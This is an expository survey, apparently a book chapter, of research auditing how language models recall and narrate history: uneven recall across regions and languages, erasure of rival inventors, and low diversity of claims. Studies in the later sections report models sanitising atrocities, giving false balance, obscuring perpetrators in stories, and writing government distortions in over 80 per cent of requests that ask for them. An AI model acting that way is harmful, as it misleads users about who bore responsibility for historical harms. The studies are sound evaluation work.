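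## Audits of what models recall by region, period and language

Experiments on invented revolts can show that a frequent account displaces a rare one, but not how often this happens when people ask about real history. To measure that, researchers ask several models the same questions and check the answers against a key, which may come from a historians' database, a state exam, news reports or a census. Every key has its own gaps and errors, some of which are easy to mistake for the model's.

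### Six hundred past societies

HiST-LLM is the test with the widest coverage of regions and periods. Hauser, Kondor and colleagues describe it in *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*. They turned part of the Seshat Global History Databank, to which researchers have been adding facts about past societies since 2011, into multiple-choice questions. That part holds about 36,000 data points on more than 600 societies, mostly from between 4000 BCE and 1850 CE. Each question names a society, a period and a feature such as writing, and offers four answers: present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent. An "inferred" answer is right when historians have only indirect evidence, so a correct answer must reflect the kind of evidence as well as whether the feature was present.

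A model that always answered "present" would be right on 47 per cent of the questions. Hauser and colleagues corrected for this by using balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on the four kinds of answer. Always answering "present" then scores 25 per cent, the same as random guessing, because it is right every time on one kind and never on the other three. In August 2024 the seven models they tested scored between 33.6 per cent (Llama-3.1-8B) and 46.0 per cent (GPT-4-Turbo). The models also had difficulty when they only had to choose between present and absent, without distinguishing direct from indirect evidence. The best score on that task was 63.2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

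Uncorrected scores overstate performance. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, an entry in a database of test results, gives its leading model 53 per cent, only about six points more than the model would get by always answering "present". The entry covers seven models and marks as unknown whether the best systems have outgrown the test. The scores date from 2024 and may be a poor guide to current models. Specialised work on history is also scarce. Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning4Sciences*, surveyed 28 disciplines and found no reasoning model built for archaeology and history.

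Models did not do best on recent European societies, even though Wikipedia's dates cluster after 1800 and its coverage favours Europe. GPT-4-Turbo scored 49.2 per cent on Latin America, 44.4 on Europe, 42.6 on Sub-Saharan Africa and 38.0 on Oceania. It scored 55.3 per cent for the years 8000 to 6000 BCE and 38.7 per cent for the years after 1500 CE.

Hauser and colleagues suggest that models perform well with the limited knowledge historians have of early periods and less well with the complexity of later ones. A simpler explanation is that many questions about early periods require little knowledge of the particular society. No village of 7000 BCE had a written legal code, and a model can infer that from the date. Regional scores might be affected in a similar way if the databank's societies are easier to guess about in some regions than in others. The low scores for Africa and Oceania fit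 the usual criticism of language models, but the middling score for Europe does not.

The answer key has weaknesses too. Most of the scholarship behind it is in English, and outside experts had reviewed only 14,000 of its 36,000 data points, although Hauser and colleagues expect further review to change fewer than 5 per cent. They also did not give the test to people, so it is hard to judge how poor a score of 46 per cent is. A specialist on Rome might do badly on questions about the chiefdoms of Hawaii.

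### Exams written for people

State exams come with human scores for comparison. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the official 2023, 2024 and 2025 papers of the *Matura*, the Polish school-leaving exam, in history. Each paper has 36 to 39 questions, mostly short ones about texts, maps, photographs or tables, and ends with an essay of at least 600 words. The models answered each question three times. The researchers followed the official marking scheme, and an experienced examiner checked the marks.

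Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 96.6 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2, while human candidates averaged 44.1. All eight models scored at or above the 94th centile of candidates every year. The exam papers and official answers are online, so the models may have seen them in training. But the models' average score was lowest on the 2023 paper, which has been online longest, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain most of their success.

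Six of the eight models did worse on Polish history than on world history, by between 2.3 and 10.8 percentage points. The human candidates' results suggest that harder Polish questions did not cause this gap, since at least three of the six questions that Trzoss and colleagues list as hardest for people concern France or Germany. The two leading models showed almost no gap. This may mean that the best models no longer have this weakness, or only that scores above 96 per cent leave little room for a gap.

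The errors clustered in the twentieth century, especially the communist period, and in questions about chronology. One question asked which of two passages from a chronicle described later events. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 could answer it, and the other six models failed every time. Trzoss and colleagues call this kind of error "source decontextualization". The models compared the passages' claims about the world but ignored who wrote them and when. In another kind of error, models named the right people and ideas but put them in the wrong period or order.

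Nearly every essay earned close to full marks, so the essays are a poor test of knowledge, but they do give some evidence of whether models accept a causal story supplied by the question. Some topics propose a thesis that a good answer should dispute, for example that wars with Turkey contributed most to Poland's decline in the seventeenth century. GPT-5.4 argued for the thesis in two-thirds of these essays and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in one-ninth. Essays that argued for the thesis lost an average of only 0.01 marks out of 15. The shares are all multiples of one-ninth, so they probably rest on nine essays per model, too few to rank the models. Still, some of the models adopted the cause named in the question when the evidence supported a different explanation.

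*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) found a similar contrast between fluent argument and exact knowledge. It compared models with about 20 history professors and doctoral students, using material from the imperial examinations that Chinese dynasties used to choose officials. The best models were competitive at historical reasoning and at writing policy essays, but they explained terms and answered factual questions far less well than historians who had access to reference works.

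Scores from different tests are not enough by themselves to measure progress. GPT-4-Turbo scored 46 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from about two years later, scored 96.6, but the two were asked very different questions. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026), a comparison of five history tests, found that performance fell sharply when the questions moved from Western to global history, from multiple choice to open-ended answers, and from material that models had probably seen in training to material they had not.

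### Ten years of events in 22 countries

*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tests models on notable events from 2015 to April 2025 in 22 countries, along with a set of worldwide events. The events come from Wikipedia pages that list them year by year. The model DeepSeek-V3 wrote questions from the news reports and other sources that these pages cite. Nine models answered 17,370 questions in English and 6,076 translations into national languages. DeepSeek-V3 also marked the answers, and agreed with a human marker on 88.5 per cent of a sample of 200.

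For 12 of the 22 countries, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo was among the worst cases. Some of this may be because training ended before the latest events. When Almeida and colleagues left out everything from 2023 onwards, nine countries were still at least 20 points behind, and the largest gap was 40 points.

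Models tended to recall events more accurately for countries with a higher gross domestic product (GDP). The rank correlation between accuracy and GDP was 0.73, where 1 would mean that both put the countries in the same order. The correlation between accuracy and population was only 0.15.

The key is very uneven, with 4,242 English questions about the United Kingdom but 144 about the Congo and 59 about Papua New Guinea. With 59 questions, chance alone can move a score of around 50 per cent by about 13 points in either direction. For the Congo the margin is about 8 points, so chance cannot explain a gap of 40 points. The long British and American lists probably include more minor events, which would make those questions harder and the measured gap too small.

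Other answer keys are even more lopsided. *HistoryBankQA* (Mandal, Khandelwal and Gupta, 2025) extracted 8.2 million dated events from English Wikipedia and about 8,000 from Russian Wikipedia, mostly because the extraction covered 4.3 million English articles and fewer than 6,000 Russian ones. An audit that pooled all the languages and drew questions at random would mostly test knowledge of English Wikipedia.

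In TiEBe, asking in the national language changed average accuracy by less than three points for 10 of the 16 countries where Almeida and colleagues could compare. But accuracy fell sharply when questions about Ethiopia were asked in Amharic and questions about Papua New Guinea in Tok Pisin. Models already recall less about these two countries, and people there who ask in these languages get even less accurate answers.

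The older Chinese model Qwen2-72B lost the most accuracy outside English, mainly because it refused to answer more often. TiEBe counts both refusals and invented answers as errors, although a refusal at least warns the user.

### A weak patch between 1900 and 1940

A census is a better answer key than a list of notable events because it aims to count everyone. *What Do Language Models Know About the Past?*, presented in August 2026, compared six models' estimates of the occupations of the US labour force with census figures from 1850 to 2024. The estimates matched the census well for 1850 to 1880 and for 1950 to 2024, but poorly for 1900 to 1940. The pattern was the same for all six models, regardless of size or design.

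The study suggests that gaps in the training corpora are the reason. Sources from the early twentieth century may still be under copyright, yet too old to be well documented on the internet. This explanation is plausible for the 1930s but less convincing for the first two decades of the century, since American books from those years are long out of copyright and well represented in Harvard's scanned collection.

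The labour force was also changing quickly as people left farms for factories and offices. A model that had learned roughly what work Americans did in 1870 and in 1960, and estimated the years between, might make its largest errors in the middle of that period. If so, the errors would reflect how models estimate more than what libraries have scanned. Researchers could check by asking models about early twentieth-century facts that changed more slowly.

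Errors in the middle of the period also matter for emplotment, the arrangement of events into a story. A model asked how American work changed between 1850 and today could describe the start and end of that period accurately but be unreliable on the decades when much of the change took place.

### Who invented the radio?

Some historical questions have no single right answer. Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi with inventing the radio, while Russia honours Alexander Popov every year on Radio Day. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 21 such disputes to examine whom models mention. They wrote an open question for each, such as "Who invented the radio?", and others that named two claimants, such as "Was the radio invented by Marconi or by Popov?" They put these into twelve languages, which gave 1,380 questions. In June 2026 they asked each of eleven models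 every question five times and obtained 75,896 usable answers.

Another language model sorted the answers. It classed an answer as erasure if the answer presented one claimant as settled fact and named no rival, and it recorded which claimants each answer named. A second model from a different developer repeated most of the work, and the two models agreed on 98.4 per cent of the decisions about which claimants an answer named.

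Only 4.6 per cent of the answers erased all rivals. Another 34.9 per cent named a main claimant but acknowledged a rival or some doubt, and 60.5 per cent presented the matter as unresolved. The overall figure understates how often most users would encounter erasure, because only about 18 per cent of the questions were open, and a person who has never heard of Popov can only ask an open question. Open questions led to erasure 11.2 per cent of the time, compared with 3.1 per cent for questions that named two claimants.

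Erasure was most common for insulin, at 23.6 per cent, followed by the liquid-fuel rocket at 16.2 per cent and the aeroplane at 10.0 per cent. In all three disputes, a dominant claimant from the English-speaking world faces less famous rivals from elsewhere. No answer about calculus erased either Newton or Leibniz. Erasure rates also varied by model, from 0.7 per cent for GLM-5.1 to 11.5 per cent for Grok 4.3. Guey and colleagues attribute part of this variation to short answers, which have less room for rivals. Qwen 3.6 Plus is a clear exception, with some of the longest answers and an erasure rate of 10.3 per cent.

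The language of the question had a large effect on some names and none on others. Guey and colleagues assigned each claimant the language of the country that mainly makes the claim and compared answers in that language with answers in the other eleven.

| Claimant | Invention or discovery | Associated language | Named when asked in that language | Named when asked in other languages | Difference in points |
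|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov | Radio | Russian | 85% | 48% | +37 |
| Bi Sheng | Movable type | Chinese | 98% | 79% | +19 |
| Santos-Dumont | Aeroplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% | +15 |
| Choe Yun-ui | Movable type | Korean | 71% | 59% | +11 |
| Meucci | Telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% | +6 |
| Wright brothers | Aeroplane | English | 99% | 98% | +2 |
| Bell | Telephone | English | 100% | 100% | 0 |
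| Newton | Calculus | English | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Mendeleev | Periodic table | Russian | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Paulescu | Insulin | Romanian | 68% | 69% | −1 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that models recall the powerful in every language but reliably recall the less powerful only in their own. The table mostly supports this, but worldwide fame seems to matter more than speaking English. Mendeleev, Leibniz and the German car-maker Karl Benz appeared in practically every answer about their inventions, as Bell did. Models did not name Paulescu more often in Romanian, or the chemist Carl Scheele more often in Swedish, although neither was already named in every answer. The models may have seen too little Romanian and Swedish text for the language to make a difference, but two cases are too few to tell.

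The average effect of asking in the associated language was an odds ratio of 1.80, estimated with a statistical model that allowed for the length of the answer, the form of the question, and each claimant's prominence and public honours. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A name that appears in half of all answers has odds of 1, and multiplying these by 1.80 raises its probability to 64 per cent. A name that already appears in 98 per cent of answers has odds of 49, and the same multiplication raises its probability only to 98.9 per cent. One ratio can therefore describe a large change for an obscure claimant and almost none for Bell. Across all claimants, asking in the associated language raised the chance of a mention by 6.3 percentage points on average.

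The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.33 to 2.43, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The ratio stayed at or above 1.48 when any one dispute or model was left out. For open questions alone it was 3.01, which suggests that language matters most when the user supplies no names.

As a control, the study included magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), whose three main claimants all come from English-speaking countries. Asking in English should therefore not help any of them, and a gain would point to a cause other than national rivalry. Guey and colleagues report little or no effect, yet the three men did gain between 2 and 4 points in English. Peter Mansfield's rise from 94 to 98 per cent is an odds ratio of about 3, larger than the study's main result. Something other than national rivalry can evidently produce small gains. It might explain Meucci's 6 points, but Popov's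 37 and Bi Sheng's 19 are far too large.

The design has other limits. Models replied in the language of the question 99.2 per cent of the time, so the effect could arise when the model reads a Russian question or when it writes a Russian answer. Asking in Russian for a reply in English would separate the two. No human checked the sorting of the answers. Nine of the twelve languages are European, most of the disputes concern Western technology, and Bi Sheng is the only Chinese claimant.

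Guey and colleagues interpret the pattern as a form of "banal nationalism", the sociologist Michael Billig's term for the routine, barely noticed reminders of nationhood in everyday life. They add that a model has no national loyalties and may only be reproducing which names occur together in each language. Telling a Russian reader about Popov is not a fault, but it is a problem that neither the Russian reader nor the English one learns that the answer would have been different in another language.

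An answer about the radio will hurt few people. Answers can do more harm on the 500 contested events in *Preserving Historical Truth*, which tests whether models repeat revisionist accounts, and on political subjects where other researchers have traced language effects to state media.

### Fewer different claims than a web search

A model can answer accurately every time and still mention the same few facts. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how varied models' answers are. They chose 155 topics, most of them people and events from 12 countries, including the Dreyfus affair, the Soweto uprising and the Jallianwala Bagh massacre. They put each topic into 200 typical user requests, such as a request for an essay. They collected 1.7 million answers from 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025, then used software to split the answers into 70 million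 individual claims and group the claims by meaning.

Their measure comes from ecology, where researchers use it to describe the variety of species in a habitat:

*D* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group *i*. *D* equals the number of groups when all are equally common, and falls as a few groups come to dominate. The three accounts of a revolt, with shares of 70, 25 and 5 per cent, give a *D* of about 2.1. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5, which changed the shares to 88.3, 11.3 and 0.5 per cent, lowers *D* to about 1.5, even though all three accounts still occur.

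Variety has grown over the past few years in every model family tested except Qwen, which is evidence against the common view that models are narrowing what people can learn. GPT-5 had the highest average score of any model, 2,621, but the text of the top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110, about 19 per cent more. Giving the models pages from a web search to answer from raised their scores considerably, most of all on topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China. Topics gained more when the search results about their country were more varied.

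False claims raise a model's score on this measure, as true ones do. A model that invents a new date for a massacre in every answer makes more distinct claims than one that always gives the right date. The study also found that small models produce more varied claims than large ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat themselves, but small models may also make more errors. They acknowledge that diversity must be considered together with accuracy.

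The comparison with Google has a similar problem, because web pages contain errors too. It also matches one model against dozens of authors, when few people would read 40 pages about the Dreyfus affair. It is probably fairest as a comparison of what a whole population might learn from each source. If models amplify frequent accounts, their answers should be less varied than the web. But search results are not a training corpus, so the study cannot show how much of the narrowing was already in the data.

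For eight countries, Wright and colleagues also compared models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The models represented claims from the English articles significantly better for five countries, and there was no significant difference for the other three. All the requests were in English, so these results describe what someone asking in English gets. Asking in Portuguese brings up Santos-Dumont more often and might also bring up more of Brazil's own account of the Paraguayan War, but the researchers did not test that.

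### Whether frequency is the cause

Together, these audits leave little doubt that recall is uneven. Most of the researchers suspect that the training corpora are the cause, but none counted the relevant documents in a tested model's corpus, which developers seldom release.

The correlation with GDP in TiEBe is the most suggestive evidence, because rich countries publish more. But GDP may also correlate with other factors that affect the score. News reports from rich countries may be easier to turn into clear questions, and editors may maintain those countries' Wikipedia pages more carefully. A badly worded question about the Congo would lower accuracy even if the corpus had plenty of text about the event.

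Guey and colleagues came closest to testing directly whether the amount of text explains such differences between languages. If Popov does better in Russian because Russian text about him is plentiful, controlling for the amount of text should shrink his advantage. They estimated that amount roughly, from the size of each claimant's Wikipedia article in each language. The odds ratio fell only slightly, from 1.59 to 1.50 in this version of the analysis, and article size had no clear effect of its own.

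This is weak evidence against the simplest version of the frequency explanation. Kandpal and colleagues found that recall depended on documents that mention both halves of a fact together. A long Russian article about Popov's life may connect him with the invention of radio only a few times, while thousands of short pieces published every Radio Day do so in their first sentence. Public honours may be a better guide to how much of that kind of text exists. Guey and colleagues counted up to eight forms of commemoration for each claimant, such as stamps, statues and holidays, and found a stronger language effect for claimants who had more of them. Popov had all eight, but Choe Yun-ui had none and still gained 11 points in Korean, so honours cannot be the whole explanation either.

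Some omissions cannot come from gaps in the training data, because naming two claimants in the question cut erasure from 11.2 to 3.1 per cent in the same models. Part of that drop is trivial, since a model can repeat a name it has just read. The rest fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models store many facts they do not produce when asked directly.

Models such as OLMo, whose training corpus is public, allow a better test. Researchers could count the documents that connect each event in TiEBe with its country, and then compare Congolese and American events that have equal counts. If the gap disappeared, the obvious remedy would be to collect more text about the Congo. If it remained, they would have to look for the cause in the wording of the questions, in post-training or in the way the model retrieves what it has learned.

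## Analyses of how models frame and narrate events

A model can recall an event correctly and still describe it misleadingly. For example, an answer that calls a famine caused by the state a time of "agricultural difficulties" could pass a test of recall if it names the right country and decade. To catch such answers, researchers have to compare what a model writes with a fuller account of the event.

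### Five hundred events with two accounts each

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) did this for 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, nearly all since 1900. Its dataset, HistoricalMisinfo (mentioned earlier as *Preserving Historical Truth*), has two short reference accounts of each event. One follows mainstream scholarship, and the other is a distortion that a government or political movement has promoted. In 1957, for example, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union. The factual account describes contaminated villages, evacuations and a cover-up. In the distorted account, there was only a small industrial accident, and reports of radiation were rumours or foreign lies.

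A language model instructed to use neutral wording wrote 11 requests about each event, including a plain question and requests for a museum label and a textbook chapter. Five mid-sized models answered all 5,500 requests, and three other models judged whether each answer was closer to the factual account. The table shows the share of answers that most of the judges did not judge closer to the factual account. The last column comes from a second set of requests, which explicitly asked for the distortion.

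| Model | Neutral requests | Requests for the distorted version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

The judges then sorted the failures into four kinds. For GPT-4.1-mini under neutral requests, the shares were:

- Endorsement (0.8 per cent): the answer presents the distortion as true.
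- Sanitisation (54.5 per cent): the answer mentions the event but drops or softens its gravest facts.
- False balance (28.5 per cent): the answer treats the factual account and the distortion as equally valid.
- Mostly factual (16.2 per cent): the answer admits the core facts but hedges or makes small errors.

Endorsement was rare in every model. Its share of failures was highest for Mistral-7B, at 4.2 per cent, or about one in 75 of all the model's answers. For GPT-4.1-mini, it was about one in 1,100 answers. Sanitisation was much more common, at roughly 6 per cent of all GPT-4.1-mini's answers and 14 per cent of Mistral-7B's. Ortu and colleagues call sanitisation the dominant failure in all five models, but in their own figures for Grok-3-mini, false balance was more common, at 44.7 per cent of failures compared with at most 41.6 per cent for sanitisation.

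The headline failure rates are somewhat too high because they count mostly factual answers as failures, and these made up a quarter of Qwen3-32B's failures. The rates also depend on the judge. One judge failed 8.3 per cent of GPT-4.1-mini's neutral answers and another failed 28.2 per cent, although all three judges agreed that Grok-3-mini did best and Mistral-7B worst. The judges gave the same score on the four-way scale only 59 per cent of the time. Five graduate students in language technology also labelled 30 answers, and the majority of the judges matched the majority of the students on 86 per cent of them. This supports the pass-or-fail decisions, but 30 answers are too few to test the four-way scale.

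No professional historian helped write the reference accounts or judge the answers. Seven countries (China, Russia with the Soviet Union, Germany, Japan, Guinea, North Korea and the Philippines) account for 84.2 per cent of the events. The United States and Britain have two events each, and France and Belgium have none, so the test can show little about how models describe Western colonial rule.

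Most of the differences between countries are also weak evidence. Iran's failure rate of 52.7 per cent is the highest, but it comes from a single event. Guinea's rate of 38.4 per cent is more interesting because it comes from 50 events and 2,750 answers, and it is more than three times the rate for Germany or Russia. Ortu and colleagues suggest that models do worse where there is little good documentation in English, which would fit the experiments on rare facts. Errors in the reference accounts could also contribute. One Guinean entry is titled "Guinea's 1960 'Cultural Revolution'", but its factual account dates the start to 1968.

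All five models are smaller and older than the leading models of late 2026, which may do better. The models seldom state outright falsehoods and much more often leave out or soften the worst of what happened, and this pattern is probably the more durable finding.

### How an answer loses the people responsible

Sanitisation often takes place in the grammar of a single sentence. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) describes four constructions that can hide responsibility, using reports of police killings as examples. The entry for 1907 in the chronicle of Varn, "Police shoot dead three labourers on strike at the dam", can be rewritten in each of these ways:

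- With a passive verb: "Three labourers were shot dead by police."
- With a passive verb and no agent: "Three labourers were shot dead."
- With a noun in place of the verb: "The strike led to a fatal shooting."
- With a verb that needs no agent: "Three labourers died during the strike."

All four sentences are true. The passive version still names the police, though less prominently. A reader of the last sentence, however, could think the labourers died in an accident.

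An answer can also obscure who was responsible by starting the story late. Bu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation into Value Misalignment in LLM-Generated Texts for Cultural Heritage*, asked a model why the Benin Bronzes, artworks from the West African Kingdom of Benin, are in an American museum. The answer emphasised that the museum had "purchased" them and played down that British forces had looted them in a colonial war. Both can be true, since a museum can buy looted objects, but starting with the purchase makes the story about collecting rather than plunder.

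Bu and colleagues found problems in over 65 per cent of answers to 1,066 questions and tasks about cultural heritage. This rate covers eight kinds of problem, including wrong dates, vague answers and admissions of ignorance, so it does not measure sanitisation alone. It is also a poor guide to what users of current chatbots see, because answers were limited to 70 words, the five models were small, and the paper's download links lead to versions that had apparently not been post-trained as assistants.

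Two of their other examples show why false balance is hard to define. They faulted one answer for stating as fact that the Chinese archaeological site of Erlitou belonged to the Xia dynasty, which scholars dispute, and another for praising the removal of a Confederate general's statue without mentioning people who regard the statue as part of Southern heritage. Both answers left out a second view, whereas Ortu and colleagues penalised answers that gave one too much credit.

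These standards are compatible if balance suits only questions that the evidence has not settled. Scholars can use the finds to argue about which group Erlitou belongs to. The general's statue is a harder case, because people can agree on everything he did and still disagree about what to do with it. Any test of false balance therefore depends on someone deciding which disputes are real, and in HistoricalMisinfo the researchers made that decision.

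### The kind of text and the plot

The kind of text a user asks for also affects the answer. In HistoricalMisinfo, failures were most common in social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches. They were least common in fact checks, structured data records and textbook chapters. The models and events were the same for every format, so differences in training data between events cannot explain the pattern.

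Ortu and colleagues suggest that short and persuasive formats encourage omission. A post of 280 characters has little room for perpetrators, victims and causes. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because speeches of 350 or 400 words did worse than answers of about 150 words to plain questions. The high failure rate for debates comes partly from the scoring. Models were asked for one paragraph on each side of a claim, and a model that wrote exactly that, without a verdict, could fail for false balance.

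Emplotment may also explain the results. The data record resembles a chronicle, with fields for dates, place, key figures, casualties and sources, and an empty casualty field is easy to notice. A commemorative speech has to unite its audience around a meaning, such as endurance or reconciliation, and a detailed account of who killed whom may make that harder. This is only a plausible reading, because the study did not classify plots.

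A request for a museum label mentioned a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957 but did not name Kyshtym. The model wrote about a dam that burst and killed hundreds of people, and ended with a lesson about "the human cost of rapid industrialization". In White's terms the label is a tragedy, a fall from which the onlookers learn something, but its facts are wrong and it omits the radiation and the cover-up. The vagueness of the request partly explains the error, but the model could have asked which accident the user meant.

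In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) tested the effect of storytelling more directly. They gave small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 2,000 news articles to rewrite, once as a summary and once as a story told by an assigned narrator, such as a victim, a perpetrator or an outside observer. The models had the article as input both times, so missing knowledge cannot explain the differences between the two versions.

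Two models from the other developers checked each text for changes in responsibility, including no longer saying who committed a harmful act, swapping perpetrator and victim, and separating a cause from its effect. The judges disregarded changes that the narrator's point of view could justify. For articles about the gravest events, at least one judge found an unjustified change in 40.0 per cent of the stories and 9.5 per cent of the summaries, compared with 23.5 and 6.0 per cent for neutral events. The two judges agreed on far fewer cases, 6.4 per cent of all stories and 0.4 per cent of all summaries, but the relative difference between stories and summaries was larger in these cases.

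Of the changes that affected the perpetrator and had a clear direction, 67.4 per cent reduced the perpetrator's responsibility. In one article, police arrested a man who had allegedly persuaded his former partner to come to his home and then raped her. In the story, the man invites her to talk, and the conversation, not the man, is the subject of the active verb in "escalated into an alleged sexual assault".

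Simple automatic checks would miss these changes in responsibility. Passive verbs made up 13.5 per cent of verbs in the articles but only 6.5 per cent in the stories, so a program that counts passives would rate the stories as clearer about responsibility. Checking individual facts can also miss the changes. Among 562 stories that did not contradict the article, at least one judge found a change in responsibility in 34 per cent. The tragedy and the romance of Varn would also pass a fact check.

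The experiment used news, and asking for a story from an assigned narrator invites more invention than asking for history. People also found it hard to judge which changes the narrator's viewpoint justified. When three of the researchers re-examined 18 cases on which the judges had disagreed, they agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. Still, the comparison is the best available evidence that storytelling itself can obscure who was responsible. It also shows that even summaries often drop substantial content, which is another reason to be careful with summaries of testimony, like the one that left out Luisa D.'s mother.

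### When users ask for the distortion

The last column of the table shows that every model wrote the distorted version for more than 80 per cent of the requests that asked for it. These requests called for, for instance, a patriotic perspective or a defence of a country against "false accusations". Ortu and colleagues regard the results as a failure of the models' safety training.

Giving a government's version of a famine on request is a different fault from sanitising an answer to a neutral question. Someone who asks neutrally has no way of knowing that the answer leaves out who caused the famine, whereas someone who asks for the government's version at least knows which version they will get. They may also have a good reason to ask, such as writing a minister's speech for a novel or preparing a lesson on propaganda.

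This argument has limits. The requests were written to sound as if they came from people with strong convictions, and someone who believes the accusations are false will take a confident defence as confirmation. Other people may read the speech or post without seeing the request that produced it. A model could reduce both problems by attributing the claims to the government or adding a correction, but the pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish an attributed defence from a flat denial, as long as neither rejects the distortion.

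The rates of 80.7 to 96.9 per cent are therefore best understood as a measure of how readily these models will write propaganda, which matters to anyone worried about its cost and volume. The neutral rates are more relevant to an ordinary user who wants to know what happened.

### Historical stories in and out of school

Most of these tests lack a human comparison, so they don't show whether people would do better. *ChatGPT-Generated and Student-Written Historical Narratives* (Kindenberg, 2024) compares three stories that Swedish eighth-graders wrote about European colonisation with six that GPT-4 wrote from the same prompts. GPT-4 wrote two versions for each prompt, the second after feedback asking for more depth.

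GPT-4 wrote more polished prose than the students and made fewer factual mistakes. One student had Pizarro's men arrive by boat at Machu Picchu, which is far from the sea. But the students were better at telling stories in retrospect, a basic technique of historical narrative that GPT-4 never used. In one student's story about Columbus, a sailor looks back thirty years later and connects the voyage to the conquests that followed. GPT-4's sailor keeps a diary that begins on 3 August 1492, when nobody on board could know what the voyage would lead to.

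When asked for deeper analysis, GPT-4 kept the diary but gave the diarist hindsight. On the day of departure, the sailor now calls it "a pivotal juncture in history". In another revised story, an inhabitant of the Inca Empire explains how silver from Potosí later financed wars and linked global markets. The economic history is correct, but the narrator could not have known it. Historians can decide which events began or ended a process only by looking back, so the narrator's position in time affects emplotment as well as style.

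The revised stories were also less personal. A student who wrote as an Inca girl described her horror when the conquerors maimed her best friend, while GPT-4's narrators criticised the conquest in abstract terms. The comparison is very small, and the students were probably not typical, since only three in a group of 49 finished a story of this kind. GPT-4 is also long out of date. The study is more useful for suggesting what to look for in models' stories than for ranking models against schoolchildren.

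A model's setup can also matter. Werner (2026), in *AI's Personas and Historical Knowledge*, put five questions from a Polish history textbook to four systems. Two were ChatGPT, one with its default settings and one instructed to answer as an analytical researcher. The other two, Google's NotebookLM and an AI agent, could consult the textbook.

Default ChatGPT gave short lists of the most obvious points. When given the researcher's role, it examined the arguments themselves, writing for example that a case for Brexit based on values can withstand economic objections. The agent kept closest to what a school exercise expects, and wrote that the Leave case was more convincing for readers who cared most about control and identity. NotebookLM wrote long, essay-like answers, and its answer on Brexit included a passage about rebuilding the "national soul".

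NotebookLM also made the most striking mistake, dating Stalin's move away from the New Economic Policy, which had allowed some private trade, to 1792 instead of 1927. The passage still read smoothly because the rest of the story was in the right order. Most readers would notice that 1792 is wrong, but they might accept a date that was off by only two or three years. Access to the textbook made the answer sound authoritative but did not prevent the error. Werner describes the work as a pilot, and it cannot separate the effect of the set-up from chance because it used only one answer per question from each system.

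Jahrmann, Brandstetter and Glasauer (2025), in *ROBOPSY PL[AI]*, examined how models explain a crime whose motive historians still debate. Johann Nelböck shot his former teacher, the philosopher Moritz Schlick, in Vienna in 1936. Nelböck had a personal grudge and a diagnosis of schizophrenia, but at his trial he claimed to have acted against a "treacherous Jewish philosophy". Some scholars think that Schlick's political opponents manipulated him. In a role-playing game for visitors to an art exhibition in Vienna, ChatGPT emphasised right-wing ideology. When the researchers asked Grok and Mistral to check a record of the game, both gave more weight to personal and psychological motives.

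The tasks differed too much to establish that the models disagree about the cause of the event. The game's instructions required ChatGPT to include political events, while Grok and Mistral acted as fact-checkers. The researchers' count of names in 115 opening scenes is a fairer comparison, because every model had the same instructions. It shows that different models can select different people for the same story, at least when writing a game. Claude Sonnet 4 named Schlick in every opening, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never mentioned him. Llama 3.1 included several people who were dead by 1936.

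### Whether models keep telling the same story

The clearest evidence of a repeated plot comes from fiction. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. Each prompt asked only for a 1,500-word "potential Norwegian story" or the equivalent for another country. In most stories, the main character lives in or returns to a small town with a minor problem, and solves it by reviving a tradition and organising the community. Norwegian stories add forest spirits, and a Ghanaian one has a festival where the young relearn traditional dances. Romance is almost absent, and real conflicts appear only in softened form.

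White would probably have called this plot comedy, since it ends in reconciliation and a healthier community. A history of a civil war with the same plot might end at the peace agreement and leave out the people who never received justice. But a short story about Norway need not mention the German occupation, so these omissions are not errors in themselves. The study also used one small model and essentially one prompt.

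D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with stories people had written from the same 44 prompts on a Reddit writing forum. The basic test was to choose which of two stories had a narrative closer to that of a third, with all three written from the same prompt. People judged 100 such sets, and software that matched their choices 82 per cent of the time judged the rest.

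When a model wrote the reference story, a human's story was closer to it than a model's story only 9 to 17 per cent of the time. When a human wrote the reference, another human's story was closer only 31 per cent of the time. D K and Hatzel conclude that the leading models produce an average narrative. A model's story can resemble many human stories more than they resemble each other, just as a town in the middle of a country can be closer to each coastal town than the coastal towns are to each other. If this also holds for history, a model's account of a revolution might look reasonable to every historian who studies it but leave out most of what they disagree about.

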